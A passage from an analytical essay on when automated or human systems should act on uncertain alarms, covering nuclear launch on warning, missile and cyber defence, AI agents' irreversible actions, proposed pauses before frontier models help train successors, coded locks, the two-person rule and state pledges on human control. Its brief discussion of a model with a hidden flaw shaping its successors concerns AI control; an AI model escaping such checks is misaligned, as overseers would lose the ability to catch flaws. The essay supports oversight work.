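*M* is easy to overestimate because it includes only the harm that acting at once would prevent. Launching early does not stop the warheads already in flight, so most of the harm from a nuclear attack happens either way. If a country would lose its whole ability to retaliate by waiting, and its leaders think this would be as bad as launching by mistake, the threshold is 50 per cent. If surviving submarines could still do 90 per cent of what the whole force could do, *M* falls to a tenth of *F* and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. If they could do 99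 per cent of it, the threshold is 99 per cent. If waiting would cause no additional harm, no alarm is convincing enough to justify acting early.

Advocates of automated retaliation would put *M* higher, because an enemy that expects hesitation may be more likely to attack. That is a reason to choose a policy before a crisis, since a quick launch can no longer deter an attack once missiles seem to be in the air.

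Analysts have compared launch policies in this way since the Cold War. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) proposed a method for calculating the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond under each of four American policies, from launching on warning to launching after impact.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months. Over 100 million hours, the sensor would detect about 99 of roughly 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore 99 in 10,099, or about 1 per cent.

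A second, independent sensor might wrongly confirm only one false alarm in 1,000 and correctly confirm 99 per cent of real ones. About 10 false alarms and 98 real ones would then pass both sensors, raising *p* to about 91 per cent. But requiring both sensors to agree would increase the number of missed attacks from one to two in every hundred.

A crisis can have the same effect as the second sensor. If it raises the hourly chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the first sensor alone is about 91 per cent likely to be real. With both a crisis and a second sensor, *p* is about 99.99 per cent, which would justify acting even if a mistaken action were 1,000 times as bad as holding back.

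American practice seems to have treated a crisis much like a sensor. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a paper on accidental nuclear war quotes Bruce Blair's account of NORAD, which gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so a tense week and a faulty sensor could have triggered a false alarm. Equal weighting is right in the invented example because the crisis makes an attack 1,000 times more likely. But the effect of a real crisis is a guess, while engineers can measure how often a sensor errs. If the crisis made an attack only ten times more likely, *p* would be about 9 per cent, and a fixed rule of equal weighting would badly overstate the danger.

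First-level alarms have also been far more common in practice than in the example. NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, according to the same appendix. At 255 a year, with the same one-in-a-million chance of attack, only about one alarm in 30,000 would be real.

### How shared software ruins a second sensor

The second sensor is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the same program processes data from both sensors, and some false alarms come from a fault in the program that makes both appear to report an attack. The results outside a crisis would be as follows.

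| Share of false alarms caused by the shared program | False alarms that pass both sensors, out of 10,000 | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 110 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,009 | 9% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

If just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, a warning that seemed fairly convincing is about as likely to be false as real. If all the false alarms come from a program the sensors share, the second sensor adds no evidence, although the screen still shows two sensors in agreement. An AI that merges satellite and radar data could have the same effect, even if the sensors themselves remained completely separate.

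### What a few minutes can buy

The threshold compares acting at once with never acting, but people can often wait for better evidence before deciding. Let *D* be the loss from that delay if the alarm is real. If the evidence is certain to settle the question, waiting has an expected loss of *pD* and is better than acting at once when *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *D*). A short delay usually causes a much smaller loss than never acting, so this threshold is higher than the original one.

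Suppose *p* is 91 per cent, and *F* and *M* are both 100. Acting at once has an expected loss of 9, and never acting has one of 91. If waiting a minute would show whether the attack is real, and would add a loss of 5 if it is, the expected loss from waiting is about 4.6. Waiting is therefore better, even though the alarm is probably real. Acting at once is better only if the delay would add a loss of more than about 10 in a real attack.

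The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it exposed only four out of five false alarms and never cast doubt on a real one, waiting would have an expected loss of about 6.4, still below 9. But the check has to be able to change the decision, because a commander who would fire whatever it found gains nothing by waiting.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) gives a fuller version for an intelligence analyst who must decide when to warn a superior. In each period, the analyst updates the estimated chance of an attack, projects how the crisis may develop, and compares warning now with waiting for more signals. In the model, a missed attack becomes seriously harmful when the warning arrives too late for the planned response. Delay may therefore do almost no harm for a while and then suddenly do a great deal, and the best time to decide is often shortly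 before that point.

They apply the model to Pearl Harbor and find that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was important evidence, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. An analyst who waits can also learn from the absence of signals.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how much time leaders would have to find out whether a nuclear warning is false. It assumes that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to identify a first-level false alarm, with some alarms taking much longer. If the average is *y* minutes and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is *e*^(−*w*/*y*). The table applies this formula to the paper's most likely decision times.

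| Apparent attack | Time to decide if one kind of sensor is enough | Still unresolved | Time to decide if both kinds must agree | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% | 15 minutes | 1.3% |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% | 11 minutes | 4% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3 minutes | 40% | Almost none | Almost all |
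| Submarine missiles at Russia | Almost none | Almost all | Almost none | Almost all |

Waiting for the second kind of sensor takes about five minutes when the missiles are land-based. In the invented example, that sensor's reading raised *p* from 1 to 91 per cent, so it would be well worth the wait. Missiles from a nearby submarine arrive too soon for this, so a government that wants more evidence has to be willing to absorb the first strikes.

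### The price of another person

Requiring several people to agree is another way to catch mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly consents to a false alarm with chance *a*, and wrongly refuses a real one with chance *r*. If *n* people judge independently and all must agree, the chance that they approve a false alarm is *a*ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them blocks a real response is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *a* and *r* both at 10 per cent, the results are:

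| People who must agree | False alarm approved | Real response blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Adding a second person prevents nine wrong approvals per 100 false alarms and causes nine wrong refusals per 100 real ones. This is worthwhile if *p* is below *F*/(*F* + *M*), the same threshold as before. Adding a third person prevents less than one more wrong approval per 100 false alarms but causes about eight more wrong refusals per 100 real ones, so it is worthwhile only if the ratio of *F* to *M* is about nine times larger. Each extra person also takes time to find and brief.

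A majority vote is a compromise. With the same error rates, requiring two votes out of three would approve a response to 2.8 per cent of false alarms and block 2.8 per cent of justified responses. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies such rules for an imaginary alliance whose members jointly own their weapons. In its simulations with four members, a majority vote usually scored best, and letting one member decide alone scored worst. But the score was the rate of justified retaliation minus the rate of mistaken retaliation, which gives both errors equal weight. Unanimity may be better where a mistaken launch is much worse than a late one and false alarms are much more common than attacks.

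Aambø assumes that members judge independently, but admits that this is highly unlikely in practice. It is even less likely if everyone reads the same AI summary. Suppose the summary convinces everybody to consent in 5 per cent of false alarms. Three people would then approve about 5.1 per cent of false alarms instead of 0.1 per cent, and a hundred people would still approve 5 per cent. Each person could still refuse a real response for reasons of their own, so adding people would keep making a needed response less likely (weakening "always") while doing very little to prevent a mistaken one ("never").

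One person with separate information can prevent many of the mistaken approvals. If one of the three people reads the raw sensor data instead of the summary, and still errs 10 per cent of the time, the group would approve only about 0.6 per cent of false alarms.

### Nuclear launch

For a state with submarines at sea, *M* is small and *F* may include the destruction of both countries. If *F* is 1,000 times *M*, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. A government would have to know that its sensors, software and staff were wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 such alarms, and nobody has the evidence to show that. In practice, such a state should never launch on warning, whether a person or a machine decides. It should wait at least until it can tell whether any warheads have exploded.

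AI can still help before the decision by looking for reasons to doubt an alarm. If the state has time to wait, wrongly doubting an alarm would do little harm. Letting software require another check is therefore much safer than letting it end the checking.

Governments can also create more time to decide. Barrett and colleagues modelled the effect of the United States and Russia keeping their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that the missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median chance of an accidental nuclear war fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent a year if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. They also tested Podvig's proposal to secretly take forces off alert half the time, so that an attacker could never know when it was safe to strike. If both countries did this, the modelled risk fell by about half.

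Barrett and colleagues rightly put more weight on trends than on particular values. Because no leader has faced a high-level false alarm in a crisis, they assumed that the chance of a launch then could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. They also assumed that Russian procedures work much like American ones, although the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before launching. The finding that more time reduces the risk is much more reliable, because it depends only on officers continuing to resolve alarms while they wait.

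*M* is much larger for a state whose few weapons an enemy could find and destroy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects that states less confident in their ability to strike back are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Under the threshold rule, such a state would have more reason to act quickly. But the state could also reduce *M* directly by making its weapons harder to find or its chain of command harder to destroy, which would make every later hesitation less harmful.

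### Missile interception

When a missile is seconds from a ship or a city, *M* is the loss of the ship or part of the city, which acting in time can prevent. If the sky is otherwise empty, *F* is a wasted interceptor. With *M* at 100 times *F*, the threshold for firing is about 1 per cent, so it can make sense to fire even when the alarm is almost certainly false. Waiting 20 seconds for a person to approve the shot would make the defence worse.

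A mistaken shot can kill hundreds of people where airliners fly, as they did around the Vincennes. So the same interceptor can have a very small *F* in one place and a very large one in another. If a mistaken shot might kill as many people as the missile would, the threshold rises to 50 per cent or more.

Before an attack, while there is time to check flight schedules and test the software, a commander could decide where and when the system may fire by itself. It might be allowed to fire without approval at objects that move faster than any aircraft, or in closed airspace, but need approval for anything that could be an airliner. The permission should expire, because airspace that is empty at midnight may be full of airliners by morning.

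In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin lists signs that a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise carries lower risk: the stakes are small, people have time to review the output, there are clear ways to judge success, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. Missile interception has high stakes and leaves almost no time for review, but automating it may still be right because the alternative is to let the missile hit. Lin's list helps identify lower-risk uses, but some high-risk uses are still safer than a slow human decision.

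### Automated cyber defence

A program that detects an intruder on an office computer can cut that machine off from the network. One person loses an hour's work if the alarm is false, but a real intruder could reach the whole company within minutes. If the harm from a missed intrusion (*M*) is 1,000 times the harm from a false alarm (*F*), the software should isolate the computer whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore act even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false. An employee can review the case afterwards and reconnect the machine.

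The case for letting software act without approval is weaker if it can disconnect a hospital's entire network, or if an attacker can trigger false alarms on purpose and so use the defence to shut down the victim. One precaution is to let the program isolate a few machines immediately but require a person's approval to isolate more, because the harm from many small mistakes adds up.

Striking back at the apparent source of an attack is harder to justify. The computer at the other end may belong to a bystander whose machine the attacker has taken over, and a foreign government may read the counterattack as something larger. Lin gives the related example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner might see the attack as a strategic threat. The loss from a mistaken action therefore includes the effects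 of how others respond. Cutting the connection also usually prevents as much damage as striking back would, so *M* is small.

Nuclear command systems need special care even with defensive measures. Disconnecting a suspicious computer is normally one of the safest things a program can do, but Blair reported that in a crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as evidence of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. If software cut off an early-warning radar to protect it from hackers, officers who did not know the reason could mistake the outage for the start of a war. Any such software would have to report to the warning centre what it had done and why.

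### Software agents and actions they cannot undo

An AI agent that deletes a database, transfers money or publishes a private document usually has little reason to hurry. Here *p* is the chance that the action is right. Suppose a mistaken deletion would do 10,000 times as much harm as a short delay to a correct one. The threshold for acting without approval is then 99.99 per cent, so even an agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 should wait.

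Making the action reversible is often better. If "deleted" files go into a store for 30 days, a mistake might do only ten times as much harm as the delay, which lowers the threshold to 91 per cent. The same agent can now act alone. The user also receives fewer approval requests and is more likely to read them. But the store protects the files only if somebody would notice within 30 days that they were missing, and if the agent cannot empty the store itself.

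Some actions are difficult or impossible to undo. Nobody can make a stranger forget a published medical record, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. Agents should prepare these actions and leave a person to carry them out. The person needs to see what will change, not just the agent's description of it.

### Waiting before a stronger model builds the next

AI companies now use their own models to help develop better ones. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period for this work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period. The proposed legislation would also include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

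This decision is about whether to delay when no alarm has been raised. *F* is the loss from letting a model with a hidden flaw shape its successors, which might be impossible to undo. *M* is the loss from starting later with a sound model, including delayed benefits and ground lost to competitors. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had given the main reason for waiting when he argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

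The right length of delay depends on how quickly testers find flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month of testing has an even chance of exposing a serious flaw if there is one. A wait of 14 days would catch about 28 per cent of these flaws, 60 days would catch 75 per cent, and 90 days would catch 88 per cent. The third month adds much less than the first, so at some point another month of delay does more harm than good. If the tests cannot detect a flaw, waiting longer will not catch it.

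Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and may lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of competitive pressure. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says that during that time it moved more people to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that a delay can produce useful work, though we can't tell from the number alone how serious the issues were or how many the staff would have found anyway.

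In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. The effect of a pause therefore depends on which work stops as well as how long the pause lasts. These estimates cover only the delay in dangerous models, not what testers would learn in the meantime.

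### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Nobody has good data on how often nuclear attacks happen. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study from Stanford, acknowledges that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" with so little evidence, and asks how decision-makers should treat that uncertainty.

A rough range for the probability of an attack is often enough to make a decision. In the invented example, suppose the hourly chance of an attack is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in 100,000. An alarm from one sensor would then have a 0.1 to 9 per cent chance of being real. Nobody should launch at either figure unless a mistaken launch would do far less harm than a late one. If two sensors raise the alarm, the chance is 50 to 99 per cent, and the right choice may depend on the exact figure, which nobody knows. That uncertainty is a good reason to take reversible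 steps, such as sending crews to their aircraft, and to look for more evidence.

Uncertainty also counts more heavily against acting when the threshold is very high. To claim that *p* is above 99.9 per cent, someone must be confident that the combined chance of all the faults nobody has thought of is less than one in 1,000. A rough estimate is enough for a threshold of 1 per cent, as in some cases of interception.

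### What if rivals move faster?

A rival's speed matters only if it increases *M*. An enemy with automated weapons may be able to attack sooner, but a country whose submarines will survive the attack doesn't have to reply quickly. Speed does matter to a ship under attack by a swarm of drones, because its crew may have no time to approve each shot.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that waits 90 days alone could therefore fall behind. If the law makes every company wait, their order need not change. *M* is thus larger for one company acting alone than for the whole industry acting together, which is a strong argument for making the wait compulsory.

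Supporters of slowing down disagree about how to deal with China, which a national law would not bind. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement.

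They could all be right about a wait of 60 to 90 days, which probably fits within the lead. They disagree about how long it takes to learn whether a model is safe. A national rule may be enough if it takes three months, but if it takes ten years, no country could wait alone without losing its lead. That wouldn't make it safe to go ahead.

### What if AI judges better than people?

A better AI would reduce both kinds of mistake, and at some point human approval could do more harm than good. Suppose an AI approves a response to 1 per cent of false alarms and rejects a response to 1 per cent of real ones, while a person makes each mistake 10 per cent of the time. If both must approve and their errors are independent, only 0.1 per cent of false alarms lead to a response, but about 11 per cent of real ones go unanswered. That is a good trade-off for a nuclear launch by a country that can wait,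 but in missile defence it means letting through about one missile in nine to avoid a few wasted shots.

Horowitz suggests that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and stop looking for errors. Later, it may become better than they believe, and they lose its benefits by overruling it. An organisation that made human approval a permanent requirement could eventually lose those benefits too.

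But better judgement does not remove the threshold, because attacks are so rare that even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms. In the invented example, an AI would have to make false alarms 100 times rarer before an alarm from one sensor was about as likely to be real as false.

Someone also has to establish that the AI makes better decisions than people do. A company can have its software and its analysts judge the same 10,000 security alerts, find out later which alerts were real, and stop requiring approval for the actions where people add more mistakes than they prevent. A nuclear warning system cannot be tested this way, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack in which to compare its judgment with that of its officers.

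## What keeps human control real?

Human control is most secure when a weapon physically cannot fire until someone supplies a code that neither its crew nor its computers hold. Governments' promises about AI are a much weaker safeguard. In most of them, governments commit to having a person make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but don't specify what that person will know or who else in the chain of command may object.

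### Locks that need a code

Around 1960, American inspectors at a German airfield found an aircraft carrying a working American nuclear bomb, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million. Later versions of the locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

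Wiesner's memorandum listed four possible aims for the locks: to stop a single deranged person, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent troops from firing without permission in a crisis or battle, and to make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual, but that captors might bypass them. All four aims serve the "never" half of the always/never problem, but none addresses a false alarm.

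The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no device could increase both safety and readiness. The locks were renamed from "prescribed" to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive, to appease them. Wiesner accepted that a weapon would not work if its code never arrived, but noted that headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire. In an emergency, it could also give officers in the field the codes in advance. The military eventually saw an advantage in the locks because they made it safer to scatter weapons in a crisis, which would make the weapons harder for an enemy to destroy.

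Land-based missiles in the United States took longer. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had a feasibility report. According to Blair (2015), Minuteman crews had a panel that unlocked their missiles, but until 1977 its code was eight zeros, and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no crew had ever used such a code. Blair replied by citing the 1973 manual, which gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist, which had no step for entering anything else. Strategic Air Command's history also records that the code was inside the launch control centre before the 1977 change, so the lock would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch, whatever the digits were.

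The command removed the code in 1977 largely to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. With only one officer alert, the command needed a technical barrier to replace the second officer's oversight.

A coded lock can also stop a machine. If software falsely indicated that a war had begun, it could not launch a locked missile unless somebody had stored the code where the software could access it. The Minuteman panel shows how easily an organisation that values readiness can leave a code within reach.

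### The two-person rule

American rules require at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* adds that each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action in the task. By the same standard, an officer who approves an AI system's conclusions without being able to find its errors would not count as a second person.

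For missile launches, designers built the two-person rule into the equipment. Launching a Titan II missile required turning two keys at the same time, and *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. A physical barrier like this is more dependable than an instruction. Blair says that Minuteman officers had been violating the two-person rule by sleeping on duty for years before 1977, and that the Air Force ignored it.

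The two-person rule mainly prevents unauthorised launches, by stopping a lone traitor or someone who has lost their mind. It also makes an authorised launch less certain, because one officer who refuses can prevent a crew from launching. American planners reduced that risk by allowing other control centres to launch the same missiles. The rule does little against a false alarm if both officers receive the same valid order and know nothing else.

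### Who can stop the president?

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody should use another atomic bomb without his explicit authority. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces the formal policy of sole presidential authority to 1948 and finds no law that sets out a procedure for using nuclear weapons. The policy was at first meant to restrain use of the bomb, because officials expected generals to be more willing than civilians to use it. Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least through the 1960s.

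The US defense secretary only advises on a launch, and a determined president could bypass them, though many people believe the secretary must agree. The Soviet conference call brought more people into the decision, and the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. Wellerstein believes that in Russia today the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff all have terminals, and at least two of them must consent. Outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of the two.

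A second person's consent is a check only if nobody can bypass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* states that the Russian General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and could start an attack without the political leaders. During the August 1991 coup, after the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from Moscow, the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, said he changed the codes and made all three nuclear briefcases useless. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* concludes from such evidence that Soviet and Russian commanders had more power over a launch than their presidents did. Moiseyev's action may have been prudent, but it also let a general decide who could use the arsenal.

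Several American proposals would require at least one other civilian to sign off on a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter suggested requiring the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, with the president deciding alone if nobody could reach them in time. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the attorney general certify that the order was legal. Requiring more people to consent makes justified retaliation less likely as well as mistaken retaliation, so the case for it is strongest when the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. There is usually time to reach two more people in that case, because no missiles are on their way.

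### What Major Hering asked

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. After class he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*. President Nixon was then facing the Watergate scandal and was rumoured to be drinking heavily.

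The Air Force removed Hering from the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts his two years of appeals. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost his appeals, left the Air Force and became a truck driver.

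He had asked what checks existed above him, and the answer was that no one had the formal power to stop the president. He had not refused an order or said he would refuse a lawful one.

A launch officer must reject an order that fails the code check or is plainly illegal. But American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and anyone who disobeys risks being wrong. An underground crew with only a coded message has almost no evidence to overcome that presumption. The head of Strategic Command, who may speak to the president, has a better chance.

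In *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?*, Kurtz (2024) argues that the public can rely on the military's integrity to deal with an unstable president. Senior officers have also said they would refuse an illegal order. Wellerstein is less reassured because the United States says its existing war plans already respect the laws of war, so an order to carry one out might look legal even if the president had a terrible reason for giving it. He asks why, if people trust the military to act as a veto, nobody has made the veto formal.

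Kurtz may be right about an order given when there is no crisis. But a president who believes a false alarm and orders retaliation would be giving a sane, authentic and apparently lawful order. An officer could object only by saying that the warning was wrong, and would need evidence to do so.

### What governments have promised about AI

In 2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested promising that the United States would not let AI make nuclear decisions. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. The promise went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review anyway, and Britain and France adopted versions of it. Shanahan points out that their joint paper with the United States that year never mentions AI, although people often cite it as a pledge about AI. The State Department drafted similar wording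 for an international declaration on military AI, but the final text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

| Statement | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting |
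| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy by Congress |
| UN General Assembly, late 2025 | Nuclear command systems that use AI | Non-binding resolution |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions that involve AI | A US official's spoken account |

Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, says in the same interview that he would not call the Biden-Xi statement an agreement. He still counts it as a win, because getting the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting is an achievement by the standards of arms control between them. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Section 1638, an act of Congress, also states a policy that AI should not compromise the way crews validate orders, but it doesn't set a test that a system must pass.

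In late 2025, more than 110 states voted in a UN committee, and again in the full General Assembly, to urge nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia both voted against. The United States had already promised that humans would make the decision, so its vote doesn't mean it wants a machine to decide. Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system from the Soviet Union, has made no such promise.

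The Shenzhen talks of November 2026 produced a broader claim with less support. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second phrase suggests that AI might be free to take minor actions by itself, even though the first covers all military decisions. Bessent also referred to "SI" (superintelligence), the administration's term for advanced AI, so the understanding might not cover simpler software that sorts radar tracks.

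According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement on military decisions. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side explained how the understanding would work. Both governments want people to think they agree, which is still useful because diplomats can build on it. But the understanding contains no instructions for a Chinese or American officer designing a warning system next year.

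### What a promise about the final decision leaves out

In Herbert Lin's extreme case, software handles everything from the satellite data to the recommendation. A government could still keep any promise to leave the final decision to a human, because the president would make it, but the president would have no way of knowing whether the alarm was false.

The American wording of 2022 seems to deal with this because it covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, but taken literally it would require a person to approve every important step in processing the data, including each radar track that software discards as a bird or debris. Nobody plans to require this. McGuire, who suggested the promise, calls keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning. So the people behind the promise did not mean it as a ban on AI in warning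 systems, and nobody has said which steps are critical enough to need a person's approval.

The promises may also not cover what happens after the decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving a broad option and autonomous weapons already near their targets then carrying out the individual strikes. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and Vaddi is looking about 30 years ahead. McGuire expects that once a nuclear war has started, AI will make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. A promise that covers only the first launch would not help people stop a war that had already started.

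Shanahan warns that text a chatbot wrote for an unrelated purpose could end up in an intelligence assessment and then in nuclear planning, without anyone noting where it came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and is worth doing, but it depends on every analyst involved knowing which of their sources are AI-generated.

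### Why nobody can check

Inspectors can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but they can't tell by looking at a command post whether its officers study the sensor data or approve whatever the computer suggests. Even if a government let inspectors read the software, it could install a different version after they left.

Governments also have a good reason to refuse inspection, because an inspector who learned how a warning system weighs its evidence would also know how to deceive it. According to Vaddi, how each military uses AI is a closely guarded secret. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) criticizes the lack of agreed definitions or agreed means of holding anyone to account.

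In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging safety by the risk of an accident instead of requiring a human in the loop. Nuclear power regulators limit the probability of a serious accident and let engineers decide how to meet that limit. States could similarly agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below, for example, one in 10 million a year. Analysts would trace how each error, such as an AI reporting a threat that doesn't exist, could spread, and estimate the chance that backup systems and operators would all miss it.

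Their proposal addresses what matters, whether weapons go off by mistake. But nobody could show that a system met their example limit. If a serious false warning occurred once every ten years, all the later safeguards together would have to fail no more than once in a million warnings. Testers would have to run the safeguards through about three million different false alarms without a failure to establish that with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is also about 90,000 times lower than the median risk of 0.9 per cent a year that Barrett and colleagues calculated for accidental war between the United States and Russia.

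Saltini and Pan accept that the attempt might fail, but think it would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. A more modest version is easier. They suggest the general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and a government could begin to test that by running its old and new warning software on the same recorded alarms.

### Reviews, separate sensors and time

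A government can also examine its own systems without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The US Navy added coded controls to its submarine missiles, which had never had them, after an American review in the early 1990s recommended it. This is decent evidence that a review can lead to a real barrier.

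Reviewing AI will be harder because, as the organisation points out, the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and nuclear operators often don't understand the models. Earlier reviewers could also assume that equipment would keep working as designed, but a software update may change how a model behaves, so a review every ten years would be too rare. Independence also matters because the findings will be secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were lenient. Odom asked for an outside commission in 1980 for the same reason.

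The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be very effective if it simply cut the connection between an AI system and anything that transmits orders. It would be much less reliable if it had to identify which actions were escalatory, because its software could also misinterpret a crisis.

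The most valuable limit on AI in warning systems would be to keep it from becoming the only link between the sensors and the people, so that officers still have a separate route to the data, like the one that exposed the false alarm of June 1980. Keeping two routes costs money, and they will sometimes disagree during a real attack, but these are small drawbacks for a state that can wait before responding.

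A minimum decision time is harder to fit into present plans. If a rule made the president wait 15 minutes after a warning, missiles from a nearby submarine would land first. The rule would mean giving up launch on warning against that kind of attack, and a president who could waive it would probably do so just when it mattered. Blair's solution, which Wellerstein summarises, was to rely only on forces that can survive an attack, so that nobody needs to hurry. A waiting period for using nuclear weapons first would be much simpler. It could last hours, and an enemy could not exploit it by attacking, because it would not apply to retaliation.

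Protection for people who refuse also needs to depend on whether they have evidence to judge by. If every launch officer could reject a valid order without consequences, enemies might doubt that the missiles would be launched, and the officers would still have no evidence on which to base a refusal. Officers who assess warnings do have evidence, so a rule that nobody will suffer for marking an alarm as doubtful in good faith, even if it turns out to be real, would encourage doubt from the people best informed to raise it. The rule should also protect an officer who reports a possible attack that proves to be false, or people will learn to stay silent. Letting trainees ask Hering's question would also do no harm.

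### Could AI give people more time?

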